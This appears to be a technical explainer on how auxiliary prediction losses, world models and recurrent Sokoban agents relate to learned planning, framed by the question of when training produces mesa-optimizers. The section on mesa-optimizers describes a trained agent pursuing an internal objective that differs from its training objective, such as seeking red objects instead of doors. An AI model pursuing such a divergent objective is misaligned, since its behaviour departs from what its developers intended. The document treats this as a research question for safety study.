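# Auxiliary prediction tasks, world models and learned planning in reinforcement learning agents

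## What auxiliary prediction losses, learned planning and mesa-optimizers are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Many agents that use neural networks also learn to predict things such as the next reward, the next situation or the total reward still to come. The error in such a prediction is called an auxiliary prediction loss. Developers add these losses mainly because they tend to help the agent learn from less experience.

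Auxiliary prediction losses may also give a network much of what it needs to plan before planning has earned it any reward. An agent that plans needs some way to predict where its actions lead and how good the result is, and these losses train a network to make similar predictions. This matters for AI safety because it is an open question when ordinary training will produce systems that search internally for ways to reach objectives of their own.

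### Agents, returns and the Bellman equation

At each time step the agent observes the state $s$ of its environment and picks an action $a$. Its policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return from time $t$ is the total reward from then on, $G_t = \sum_k \gamma^k r_{t+k}$, where $r$ is the reward and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less (notation from Echchahed and Castro, 2025, *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The value of a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the expected return from starting in $s$ and following $\pi$. The environment does not supply this value, so many agents estimate it with an output called the critic.

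The values of neighbouring states constrain one another, and the Bellman equation expresses how:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s')\Big]$$

$R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability that this action leads to state $s'$. The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible actions and next states.

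Much of the research on learned planning uses the puzzle game Sokoban, in which the player moves up, down, left or right on a small grid and has to push every box onto a target. The player pushes a box by walking into it but can't pull one, so a box in a corner stays there, and the level becomes unsolvable unless that corner is a target. The general form of the puzzle is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on 10 by 10 grids with a wall around the edge, four boxes and four targets. The agent loses 0.1 in reward for each step and 1 for pushing a box off a target. It gains 1 for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level.

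Suppose three boxes are on their targets and the fourth is two pushes from its target. The last push earns −0.1 + 1 + 10 = 10.9, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the state before both pushes is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 10.9, or about 9.7, to an agent that plays correctly. If the agent instead pushes the box into a corner, it can expect at best −0.1 per step until time runs out, a return of about −1. The correct first push and the push into the corner both earn −0.1 immediately, so their returns differ only because of later rewards. This makes Sokoban a natural place to look for planning.

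Agents can learn to make the right push without working out any of this in advance. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used the common actor-critic method in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the return. Training makes an action more likely if it leads to a higher return than the critic estimated, and less likely if the return is lower. It also moves the critic's estimate towards the sum of the rewards received and the critic's estimate for a later state. The procedure never computes $R$ or $P$, because the environment produces the next reward and the next state. An agent is model-free if it has no separate module for predicting the environment.

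### Auxiliary losses

A network of this kind usually has a trunk, which turns the observations into an internal vector called the latent state, and several heads, which are small output modules that read the latent state. One head gives the policy and another the critic's estimate. An auxiliary loss comes with a further head that makes some prediction, and its error joins the quantity that training minimises. Echchahed and Castro give essentially this general form:

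$$L(\theta,\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n)=L_{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\,L_i(\theta,\theta_i)$$

$L_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, and $L_i$ is the error of the $i$-th prediction. The parameters $\theta$ include those of the trunk, $\theta_i$ are those of the $i$-th auxiliary head, and the weight $\lambda_i$ sets how much that prediction counts. The trunk's parameters affect every term, so each training step compromises between earning reward and predicting well. The weights need tuning, and Echchahed and Castro point out that no theory guarantees that a given prediction will help with the main task.

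*Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih et al., 2016) describes an early example, the UNREAL agent, which was trained on a single combined loss of this form. One of its auxiliary heads took three recent frames and classified the next reward as zero, positive or negative. Rewards were rare, so the researchers rebalanced the examples until half of them contained one. This would have distorted a critic, but it did no harm here because the reward predictor only shaped the features in the shared layers, and neither the policy nor the value estimate used its output.

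An auxiliary loss can train an excellent predictor without helping the policy, because the knowledge may be in the prediction head, which is not on the path from observation to action. The policy can use only what is learned in the trunk. A low prediction error is therefore weak evidence that the agent has acquired part of a planner.

Prediction losses fall into three families. In the simplest, reward and value prediction, a head estimates the immediate reward or the longer-run return from the latent state and sometimes the action. Next-state prediction trains a transition function, often in latent space, where a head predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. The third family trains value-equivalent models. These also contain a transition function, but the model only has to give the same value updates as the real environment when it replaces $R$ and $P$ on the right-hand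 side of the Bellman equation, for a chosen set of policies and value functions. The predicted state need not resemble the real one, so a value-equivalent model of Sokoban could ignore the colour of the walls.

An actor-critic agent already has a prediction loss, because its critic is trained to predict future reward. In the agents of Guez and colleagues, the policy and the value estimate come out of the same network, so value prediction shapes the shared layers even without an auxiliary loss. Adding an auxiliary prediction loss to an actor-critic agent therefore tests the effect of more prediction, not the effect of having any at all.

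### World models, plans and search

A world model consists of a transition function and a reward prediction, though the term is also used more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among the things called world models, and adds that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. For the study of planning, it is useful to distinguish explicit from implicit world models. An explicit world model is a separate module that a planning procedure can query. The game-playing system MuZero has one and runs a tree search on it. An implicit world model is encoded in the agent's own activations rather than in a separate module.

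There is a mathematical argument that capable agents must have something of the implicit sort. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that accepts goals, including sequences of up to $n$ sub-goals, and whose chance of success on each is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. They take a world model to be any approximation $\hat P$ of the transition function with bounded error, and show how to extract one from the policy alone. Their method offers the agent either-or goals and records which option it goes for, since a competent agent's choice carries information about which option is likelier to succeed. For a transition with true probability $P$, the error is at most

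$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is about 0.24 for sequences of 11 sub-goals and about 0.07 for sequences of 101. The paper proves that no procedure can recover anything informative from agents that optimise only the immediate outcome of their next action. A follow-up from Dovetail Research, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that act partly at random, although the model that can be extracted from them is worse.

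The theorem shows that an outside observer could reconstruct the transition function from the agent's choices. This could be true even if the network never uses such a function to choose, so the theorem establishes less about planning than its title might suggest. It also assumes that every state is reachable from every other and that the agent can pursue a range of goals. Neither assumption holds for the usual Sokoban agent, which has a single fixed task and can get boxes stuck. We still have to look inside a particular network to find out whether it contains a usable model.

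Researchers have used different criteria for planning. Guez and colleagues judged an agent by its behaviour, asking whether it copes with new levels, learns from little data, and solves more levels when it gets extra computation before it has to move. Bush, Chung and colleagues objected in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that some other mechanism could produce the same behaviour. They count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence.

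Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan from searching for one, which this description does not. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions. A network causally represents a plan if it meets two conditions. First, a simple model, such as a linear classifier trained on the network's activations (a probe), can read the plan from the activations. Second, altering the activations changes the plan, and with it the agent's behaviour, in the way the simple model predicts. Search means generating several possible plans, complete or partial, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. A commuter who follows a memorised route has a plan but does not search. Taufeeque and colleagues found a causally represented plan in their own Sokoban agent but no explicit search, though they had low confidence in the second finding.

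### Mesa-optimizers and reachability

Mesa-optimizers are also defined by search. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possibilities, such as actions or plans, for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Producing good results is not enough. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the searching. Training is itself an optimizer because it searches through settings of a network's parameters, and Hubinger and colleagues call its criterion the base objective. If the trained network is also an optimizer, it is a mesa-optimizer, and its objective is the mesa-objective.

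The two objectives can differ. In the paper's example, an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. Searching for red things works as well in training as searching for doors. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may navigate competently to a red object instead of a door.

Researchers disagree about whether any trained agent already fits the definition of a mesa-optimizer. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, claim that a model-free Sokoban agent does, because they found a planning process and a learned value function inside it. The answer depends largely on how strictly one reads "search" and "explicitly represented" in the definition.

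Training may never produce a mesa-optimizer, even if one would perform very well. Nearly all training methods in use improve a network by small steps, keeping changes that help. Such methods can find an algorithm only if there is a path to it along which performance rises more or less continuously. Hubinger and colleagues define reachability as the difficulty, for a given training process, of finding a given learned algorithm. They suspect that optimization algorithms are hard to reach, because a large part of the algorithm may have to be in place before performance improves at all. This is a conjecture that they did not test experimentally, and it is separate from their argument about which tasks favour learned optimizers.

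Applied to a planner, the conjecture suggests a deadlock between learning a model and learning to use it to compare plans. If a network contains a rough transition function whose output doesn't affect its choice of actions, making that function more accurate earns no extra reward, so the reward provides no training signal for improving it. If a network has machinery for comparing plans but no model, its comparisons are guesses, and acting on them is likely to reduce reward. Even with both parts present, planning may lower the return until the model is accurate enough.

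The deadlock need not be complete, because parts of an unfinished planner can be useful for other purposes. For example, a value estimate is useful to an agent that never plans. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent trained with a standard actor-critic method, so reward plus the critic's value prediction seems to have been enough at least once, in a small deterministic game. It is unclear how far this result extends to other environments and networks.

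An auxiliary prediction loss would directly address the first half of the problem, learning a model, because it penalizes inaccurate predictions whether or not the policy uses them. The question is whether such losses train the model first, and in a place where the policy can use it, so that the remaining step to planning is small enough for reward to train.

Answering this question for a given agent takes five judgements, in this order: which parts a planner would need, which of those parts each loss trains, whether the agent plans, whether the loss caused it to plan, and what the answer implies about when training could start to produce mesa-optimizers.

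## List the parts a learned planner needs and find when they start to pay

A network that plans needs six parts: a state encoding, a transition function, an evaluation of outcomes, a source of candidate actions, a loop that reuses the model and compares the results, and a connection from the comparison to the action. Reward trains some of these parts from the beginning, but others don't increase reward until the rest are in place.

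### The six parts

The state encoding must keep the facts that future reward depends on. In Sokoban these are the positions of the walls, boxes, targets and player. The transition function has to take an action as an input, because a network that only predicts what usually happens next can't distinguish pushing a box towards a target from pushing it into a corner. The evaluation may be a sum of predicted rewards, the critic's estimate for the last predicted state, or both.

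The planner also needs a source of candidate actions, since there are too many sequences to test them all. Sokoban has over a million sequences of ten moves. The loop feeds each predicted state back into the transition function to look further ahead, does the same for other candidates, and compares the results. The comparison then has to change the policy's action probabilities. Otherwise, even if planning finds the right push, the network will act as it would have without looking ahead.

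MuZero has all six parts by design, and *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes how they fit together. The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed in 2025 learned its versions of these parts from reward and a critic alone. It runs the same three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. Its activations form channels, which are grids with one number for each square of the board. Each path channel has a direction, and a high number on a square means that a box there will move in that direction.

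| Part | MuZero, as He and colleagues describe it | Sokoban network of Taufeeque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| State encoding | A function from the observation to a latent state | Encoder weights that detect boxes, targets and the player |
| Transition function | A function from a latent state and an action to the next latent state and a reward | Weights that extend a path by a square in a given direction, with negative activations at obstacles |
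| Evaluation | Predicted rewards and a value estimate | The strength of the path activations |
| Candidate actions | A policy head that favours promising actions | Path segments that start at boxes and targets |
| Loop and comparison | A hand-written tree search | Repeated ticks, in which the stronger of two conflicting paths suppresses the weaker |
| Connection to the action | The search's visit counts for each action | Channels for the next action, which the policy head reads |

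The learned parts are less separate than the designed ones. In the Sokoban network, the same activations hold the plan and give a rough estimate of its value. They don't include the penalty of 0.1 per step, but the network still tends to take the shorter of two paths, because the shorter path usually connects a box to a target in fewer ticks and then suppresses the longer one. So someone checking a network for these parts shouldn't expect a separate module for each.

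### What reward alone teaches each part

Actor-critic training estimates the gradient of the expected return $J$ with respect to the network's parameters $\theta$ roughly as follows:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

$A(s,a)$ is the amount by which the return exceeded the critic's estimate. The second factor is zero for any parameter that doesn't affect the action probabilities, so reward can't train that parameter.

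Reward starts training the state encoding in the first episodes, because even a policy that acts without planning does better if it can distinguish walls from boxes. However, reward only reinforces features that help the current policy, so the latent state may never include information that is useful only for looking ten moves ahead.

The planner can draw its candidate actions from the policy, which reward also trains directly. This works less well late in training, when the policy may put nearly all its probability on one action and leave the planner little to compare.

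Because the critic has its own loss, it learns to evaluate states whether or not the agent plans. But it learns from latent states that the encoder computes from real observations, so its estimates for predicted latent states may be meaningless unless the transition function produces them in the same format.

The transition function gets no gradient until its output reaches the policy. If the planning loop is still incomplete at that point, the gradient trains the function to output whatever helps the current policy, even if that is not a correct prediction.

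Reward doesn't improve a planning loop that has no usable model, but the architecture can provide much of the loop. The Sokoban network repeats its layers before every move, whether or not this helps. An agent called TreeQN goes further by building a tree search over latent states into the network. Hubinger and colleagues cite it as an optimizer by design, and suggest that an ordinary network with enough capacity could learn a similar algorithm.

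The connection to the action does get a signal from reward, but while the predictions are poor this signal weakens the connection.

### An illustration of the payoff threshold

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an agent can predict the result of a sequence of $H$ actions, which is called a rollout, and that each step of the prediction is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. If every step is right, acting on the rollout earns 1 more than acting on habit. If any step is wrong, it earns 0.5 less. The expected gain is

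$$p^H\cdot 1-(1-p^H)\cdot 0.5=1.5\,p^H-0.5$$

The expected gain is zero when $p = (1/3)^{1/H}$. This value is the payoff threshold, above which acting on the predictions gives a higher reward on average than ignoring them. The threshold is 0.33 for one step, 0.80 for five and 0.90 for ten. With five steps, the expected gain is −0.38 at $p = 0.6$ and +0.39 at $p = 0.9$.

Now let the policy give the rollout a weight $g$ between 0 and 1, which acts as a gate. The gain becomes $J = g\,(1.5p^H-0.5)$, and its slopes are

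$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial p}=1.5\,g\,H\,p^{H-1},\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial g}=1.5\,p^H-0.5$$

At $g = 0$ the slope in $p$ is zero, so training on reward doesn't improve the model. For five steps and $p$ below 0.80, the slope in $g$ is negative, so training on reward closes the gate. An agent that starts with a poor model and a closed gate therefore keeps both, even though it would earn more reward with a good model and an open gate.

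A prediction loss adds a slope in $p$ that doesn't depend on $g$, so it keeps improving the model while the gate is closed. Once $p$ passes 0.80, the slope in $g$ turns positive and training on reward alone opens the gate. This only works if the loss trains the transition function that the rollout uses, not a separate one inside a prediction head.

An agent can escape the trap even without a prediction loss. Suppose training moves $p$ and $g$ along their slopes at equal rates, starting from $p = 0.6$ with five steps. If $g$ starts above about 0.25, the model passes the threshold before the gate closes, and planning takes over. Below that, the gate closes first. The 0.25 figure depends on the equal rates. Random variation in training could also carry an agent across the threshold. Hubinger and colleagues similarly expect a lot to depend on how well training can escape local optima.

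The threshold also depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a correct rollout gains $b$ and a wrong one loses $c$, the break-even accuracy is $(c/(b+c))^{1/H}$. With $b = 1$ and $H = 5$, it is 0.62 when $c = 0.1$ and 0.92 when $c = 2$. Many mistakes in Sokoban, such as pushing a box into a corner, cause large losses.

The example makes a pessimistic assumption, that a single wrong step ruins the whole rollout, and an optimistic one, that the loop and the gate already exist, so training only has to set two numbers.

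### Planning can deepen one step at a time

A natural reply is that a network can start with one-step lookahead instead of five-step rollouts. One step needs only one accurate prediction, and the critic can evaluate the result. If this helps early in training, the gate opens early, and reward itself then trains the model. As the model improves, looking two steps ahead becomes useful, then three.

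Suppose the benefit of a correct rollout grows by 0.2 with each step, from 0.2 for one step to 1 for five, while a mistake still loses 0.5. One-step lookahead then beats habit once $p$ exceeds 0.71, though a five-step rollout at that accuracy would still lose about 0.22. Adding a second step improves the expected result once $p$ exceeds 0.78, a third above 0.82, and a fifth above 0.87. These increases are small enough for gradual training to follow, and reward keeps improving the model at each stage. But the agent must still reach 0.71 first, and below that it faces the same problem as before.

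There is also some theory in favour of starting shallow. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) bounds the loss of an agent that looks $H$ steps ahead with a learned model and evaluates the last state with a learned value function. In the notation of *TD-M(PC)²* (2025), which uses the same result,

$$J^{\pi^*}-J^{\pi_H}\le\frac{2}{1-\gamma^H}\Big[C(\epsilon_m,H,\gamma)+\frac{\epsilon_p}{2}+\gamma^H\xi\Big]$$

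The left side is the return of the best policy minus that of the lookahead agent. Here $\epsilon_m$ is the largest error of the transition function over all states and actions, $\epsilon_p$ is the loss from choosing imperfectly among the candidates, and $\xi$ is the largest error of the value function. $C$ is the contribution of the model error and is zero for a perfect model. The result assumes that rewards and value estimates lie between zero and fixed maxima.

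With a perfect model, perfect choice among candidates and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is $18\xi$ for one step, $8.5\xi$ for two, $5.4\xi$ for three and $2.9\xi$ for five. Each further step reduces the harm a poor critic can do, and the second step reduces it most. This supports the reply, although a lower worst-case bound doesn't guarantee higher reward.

Many standard tasks may need only shallow lookahead. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) defines the effective planning window as the smallest number of steps an agent must consider to act optimally if it ignores all later rewards. The effective horizon roughly measures how much lookahead the agent needs if it instead estimates those later rewards by playing randomly from the last state. The effective horizon was shorter than the window in 82% of the environments tested, so even a crude evaluation can often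 replace some steps of lookahead. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari) identifies properties of the rewards and transitions that limit how much an agent loses by planning over a short horizon. Both results are for lookahead with an error-free model.

The Sokoban network uses the same weights to extend a path at every square and every tick, so once it has learned to extend a path by one square, it can produce a longer path by running for longer. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied these weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40 by 40 level, though it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards. This makes gradual deepening plausible for a recurrent network in a game with simple local rules. It doesn't show that this network's planning deepened gradually during training, because the analysis concerns a network that had finished training.

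One objection to the reply is that one-step lookahead may add little in an actor-critic agent. Training already moves the policy towards actions whose returns beat the critic's estimates, so in familiar states a single step of lookahead would probably find little that the policy hasn't already learned. Any gain would have to come from unfamiliar states. If the benefit in the example is only 0.05 and a mistake still loses 0.5, one-step lookahead breaks even at 0.91, which is higher than the threshold for going straight to five steps. The gradual route therefore works only if short lookahead is useful, or if its mistakes at least do little harm.

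### How model error limits planning depth

The standard result on the effects of a wrong model is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for two environments with the same states and actions and with rewards between 0 and 1. One is the real environment and the other is the model. In every state, the model's expected reward is wrong by at most $\epsilon_R$, and its probabilities for the next state differ from the real ones by at most $\epsilon_T$ in total. Then for any policy,

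$$|V^\pi(s)-\hat V^\pi(s)|\le\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\hat V^\pi$ is the value according to the model. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that transition errors scale with its square, which makes them more serious than reward errors. If the horizon doubles, the reward term doubles and the transition term roughly quadruples.

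The bound is loose. A model with $\epsilon_T = 0.2$ misplaces at most a tenth of the probability at each step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and perfect reward predictions, the lemma allows a value error of 9, when the largest possible value is 10. It overstates the error because it lets the model misplace a fresh tenth at every step, even after most of the probability has already gone astray. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the predicted and the real distribution of states, which after $t$ steps is at least $(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$. This gives

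$$|V^\pi(s)-\hat V^\pi(s)|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

For the same model, the limit is now 4.7. The paper constructs a pair of environments that reach the bound exactly, so no tighter bound is possible under these assumptions. The overlap has the same form as $p^H$ in the illustration, with $1-\epsilon_T/2$ in place of $p$.

A planner needs accurate values for more than one policy, because it chooses the policy that looks best in the model. Lobel and Parr show that this policy falls short of the optimal policy by at most twice the value error. In the example, that bound is about 9.5 out of 10, so it rules out almost nothing for a model that is 90% right at each step. Real models can do far better than this worst case, so the lemma is more useful for explaining how errors grow with depth than for estimating any agent's threshold.

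For tasks that last a fixed number of steps $H$, *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) gives an undiscounted version of the bound. If the rewards are known, the value error is at most $H(H-1)/2$ times the one-step transition error. This multiplier is 10 for five steps and 45 for ten. It is 0 for one step, because the agent considers only the immediate reward and a wrong next state doesn't affect the value.

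Errors don't always grow this fast. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) bounds the error after $n$ steps by $\Delta(1+K+\dots+K^{n-1})$, where $\Delta$ is the one-step error and $K$ limits how much the transition function can stretch the distance between two nearby states. If $K$ is below 1, the total stays bounded because small errors fade, but if $K$ is above 1, errors can grow exponentially. For example, errors in a ball's predicted position fade as it rolls to the bottom of a bowl. In Sokoban, by contrast, a prediction that puts a box one square off can turn a solvable level into an unsolvable one.

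How far ahead should an agent plan with an imperfect model? Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, let the planner use a discount factor $\gamma$ lower than the factor $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ that defines the task. A lower factor means a shorter planning horizon. They assume non-negative rewards up to $R_{\max}$, a known reward function, and a transition function estimated from $n$ samples of every state and action. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the planner's loss is at most

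$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max}+\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_{R,\gamma}|}{\delta}}$$

$|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. $|\Pi_{R,\gamma}|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal for some transition function, given the rewards and $\gamma$. The first term is the loss from short-sighted planning, and it shrinks as $\gamma$ rises. The second is the loss from planning with a model learned from limited data. It grows with $\gamma$, partly because more policies can look optimal by chance over a longer horizon. The bound is usually lowest at an intermediate horizon, which gets longer with more data.

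The experiments supported this. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions, set $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ to 0.99, and gave the planner between 5 and 50 short trajectories of random play. The best planning discount rose with the amount of data but stayed well below 0.99. In a second test, a tree-search algorithm used an accurate simulator but could sample only a limited number of trajectories. An intermediate search depth earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as the limit rose from 5,000 to 100,000 trajectories.

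These results are the best support for the claim that planning can deepen gradually as a model improves. But they measure the best depth for planners that had all six parts from the start, so they don't show whether training in small steps would build such a planner.

Neural world models show a similar trade-off. *HaM-World* (2026) changed only the planning horizon of trained agents on four control tasks. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, return on three of the tasks was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the agent's normal setting of 6. The agent replans from a real observation at every step, so it doesn't need accurate predictions of the distant future. The best horizon can also vary within a task. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the agent learns how quickly model errors accumulate around each state and plans further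 ahead where the model is reliable.

A single accuracy figure can still mislead. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a world model called LeWorldModel on a navigation task. The version with the lowest one-step error was the worst of the three for long-horizon planning. A more accurate model may lead the planner to commit to extreme actions, but the versions also differed in how much past context they used, and three models are too few to separate the two explanations. Even so, the result is a reason not to use a prediction-loss curve to judge when planning will start to help.

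The simulation lemma also assumes that the error limit holds for every state and action. But the model is trained on the agent's own experience, which mostly reduces errors on the actions the agent already takes. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) treats this as a practical obstacle to applying its own bounds, and limits the effect of model errors by using short rollouts that branch from real states. The problem matters because planning only helps when it changes which action the agent takes, and the model has been trained least on the actions the agent usually avoids.

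He et al. measured this gap in MuZero agents on two control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and the Atari game Breakout. Predicted values were nearly exact over short horizons but less accurate at greater depth and for action sequences that the agent rarely chose. They then removed the policy head's guidance, so that the search treated all actions as equally promising, and replaced the value estimates with random rollouts in the model. Search with the learned model then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout and worked only partly in Cart Pole. As the source of candidate actions, the policy head therefore saved time and also kept the search among actions for which the model was accurate, which limited how far planning could improve on the policy. An auxiliary prediction loss is likely to leave the same gap unless the agent's experience includes enough of the actions that a planner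 would need to consider.

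## Reward and value prediction: which parts they train

Losses that predict reward or value train two of a planner's six parts, the state encoding and the evaluation. They don't train a transition function, because the prediction is a number that summarizes the future, and the network can't predict a further step from it. The UNREAL agent of Jaderberg and colleagues combines several such losses.

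### How UNREAL works

UNREAL builds on an actor-critic agent called A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), in which 32 parallel processes update one shared set of parameters. The agent passes each image through a convolutional network, which detects visual features, and then through an LSTM, a recurrent layer that carries information from one step to the next. The policy and the critic's estimate are both simple linear readouts of the LSTM. Training minimises

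$$L_{\text{UNREAL}}=L_{\text{A3C}}+\lambda_{\text{VR}}L_{\text{VR}}+\lambda_{\text{PC}}\sum_{c}L_Q^{(c)}+\lambda_{\text{RP}}L_{\text{RP}}$$

The first term is the A3C loss, which already includes the critic's loss. The other three terms are for value replay, pixel control and reward prediction. They use the agent's 2,000 most recent steps, which it keeps in a replay buffer.

The reward-prediction head predicts the next reward from the convolutional features of three frames. It bypasses the LSTM, so it can use only what those frames contain. For it to predict well, the convolutional layers must learn to recognise what appears just before a reward, such as an apple within reach.

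Value replay gives the critic extra training on stored sequences, without the rebalancing that reward prediction needs. It cuts the sequences at random points, so the critic learns from returns over varying numbers of steps. The critic can also use features that reward prediction has shaped since those sequences were stored.

In pixel control, by contrast, the agent learns how to cause changes in the image. UNREAL divides the centre of the image into a 20 by 20 grid and treats the amount of change in each cell as a separate reward. For each cell and action, a head estimates the total discounted change that would follow if the agent took that action and then acted to change that cell as much as possible. UNREAL never uses these estimates to choose its actions.

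Reward prediction trains the state encoding, and value replay trains both the encoding and the evaluation. The reward head resembles the reward predictor in a world model, but it doesn't take an action as input. In Sokoban, a head like this could learn that a reward is likely when a box is next to a target and the player is behind the box, but it couldn't predict different rewards for pushing the box and walking away.

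Pixel control takes the action into account, so it comes closer to a model. But it predicts the total change in a cell over many steps, and a planner needs a prediction of the next state.

### What UNREAL gained

Jaderberg and colleagues tested UNREAL on 13 levels of Labyrinth, a set of first-person 3D games in which the agent gathers fruit, navigates mazes or tags opponents. They scored the agents as a percentage of expert human performance. A3C alone had a mean score of 54% and a median of 45%, while UNREAL had a mean of 87% and a median of 92%. They write that the mean more than doubled, but only the median did. UNREAL also reached A3C's best score about 10 times faster. The averages come from the three best runs in a search over training settings, so typical runs scored lower.

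Adding any one of the three auxiliary losses to A3C improved performance, and combining losses improved it further. Reward and value prediction therefore account for only part of the gain.

Jaderberg and colleagues also compared three ways of learning from images on three maze levels, retuning the settings for each. Learning to control pixel changes worked best, followed by predicting the changes, then reconstructing the input image. Reconstruction sped up early learning but led to a lower final score than A3C with no added loss. They suspect that it made the network focus on irrelevant parts of the image, since rewarding objects are rarely in view. Echchahed and Castro describe this as a common failure of reconstruction losses when the relevant features take up little of the observation.

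This comparison ranks the losses by return. Ranking them by how much of a planner each one trains may give a different order. Predicting the next change in the image is arguably closer to learning a transition function than estimating total change over many steps is, but it led to less reward.

### The critic is already a prediction loss

Two of UNREAL's auxiliary losses closely resemble the one that trains A3C's critic. For a sequence of $n$ steps, the critic minimises

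$$L_V=\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}+\gamma^n\hat V(s_{t+n})-\hat V(s_t)\Big)^2$$

where $\hat V$ is the critic's estimate. UNREAL's value replay is the same loss on stored data, and its reward prediction is close to the same loss with $\gamma = 0$. UNREAL therefore adds more prediction to an agent that already had some.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) compared agents whose actor and critic share a trunk with agents that have a separate trunk for each. The agents were trained on Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. The separate critic trunk, which value prediction trains, carried 41% more information about state values than the shared trunk. The researchers also measured how easily pairs of consecutive latent states can be distinguished from non-consecutive pairs. Separating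 the trunks raised this measure by 324% in the critic's trunk and lowered it by 96% in the actor's.

The paper illustrates the difference with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The actor needs only two latent states, one for "accept" and one for "reject", and neither contains information about the next part. But to predict the return, a critic has to track what is still on the line. Learning to predict value therefore encourages a network to represent how situations follow one another, which learning to choose the right action may not do.

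This still falls short of a transition function. In the same experiment, the critic's trunk held 48% less information than the shared trunk about which action the agent had taken between two states. A planner needs this connection between actions and their results.

There is a theoretical reason to expect the gap. A critic learns about the environment as it behaves under the agent's own policy, and the transition probabilities it experiences are averages over actions:

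$$P_\pi(s'\mid s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$$

Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the features a network learns when it makes value-like predictions and moves each estimate towards the signal received plus the estimate for the next state. Under simplifying assumptions, including one prediction for each state of the environment, only features that span the leading eigenvectors of $P_\pi$ can be stable. These eigenvectors capture the main patterns in how states follow one another under the policy.

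Averaging over the policy's actions can remove information that a planner needs. Suppose action A always leads to state X, action B always leads to state Y, and the policy chooses A 90% of the time. Then $P_\pi$ gives X a probability of 0.9 and Y a probability of 0.1. It would give the same probabilities if both actions led to X 90% of the time and to Y otherwise. Even a perfectly accurate model of $P_\pi$ therefore can't be used to determine whether the choice of action decides the next state, as in the first case, or has no effect on its probabilities, as in the second.

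Some critics estimate a separate value for each action. They can rank the actions available now, but they predict only the total reward expected after each action, not the states it leads to.

### General value functions

Rewards are only one of the signals that a value function can add up. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, defined a general value function (GVF) as the expected total of any chosen signal, under any chosen policy, up to any chosen stopping point:

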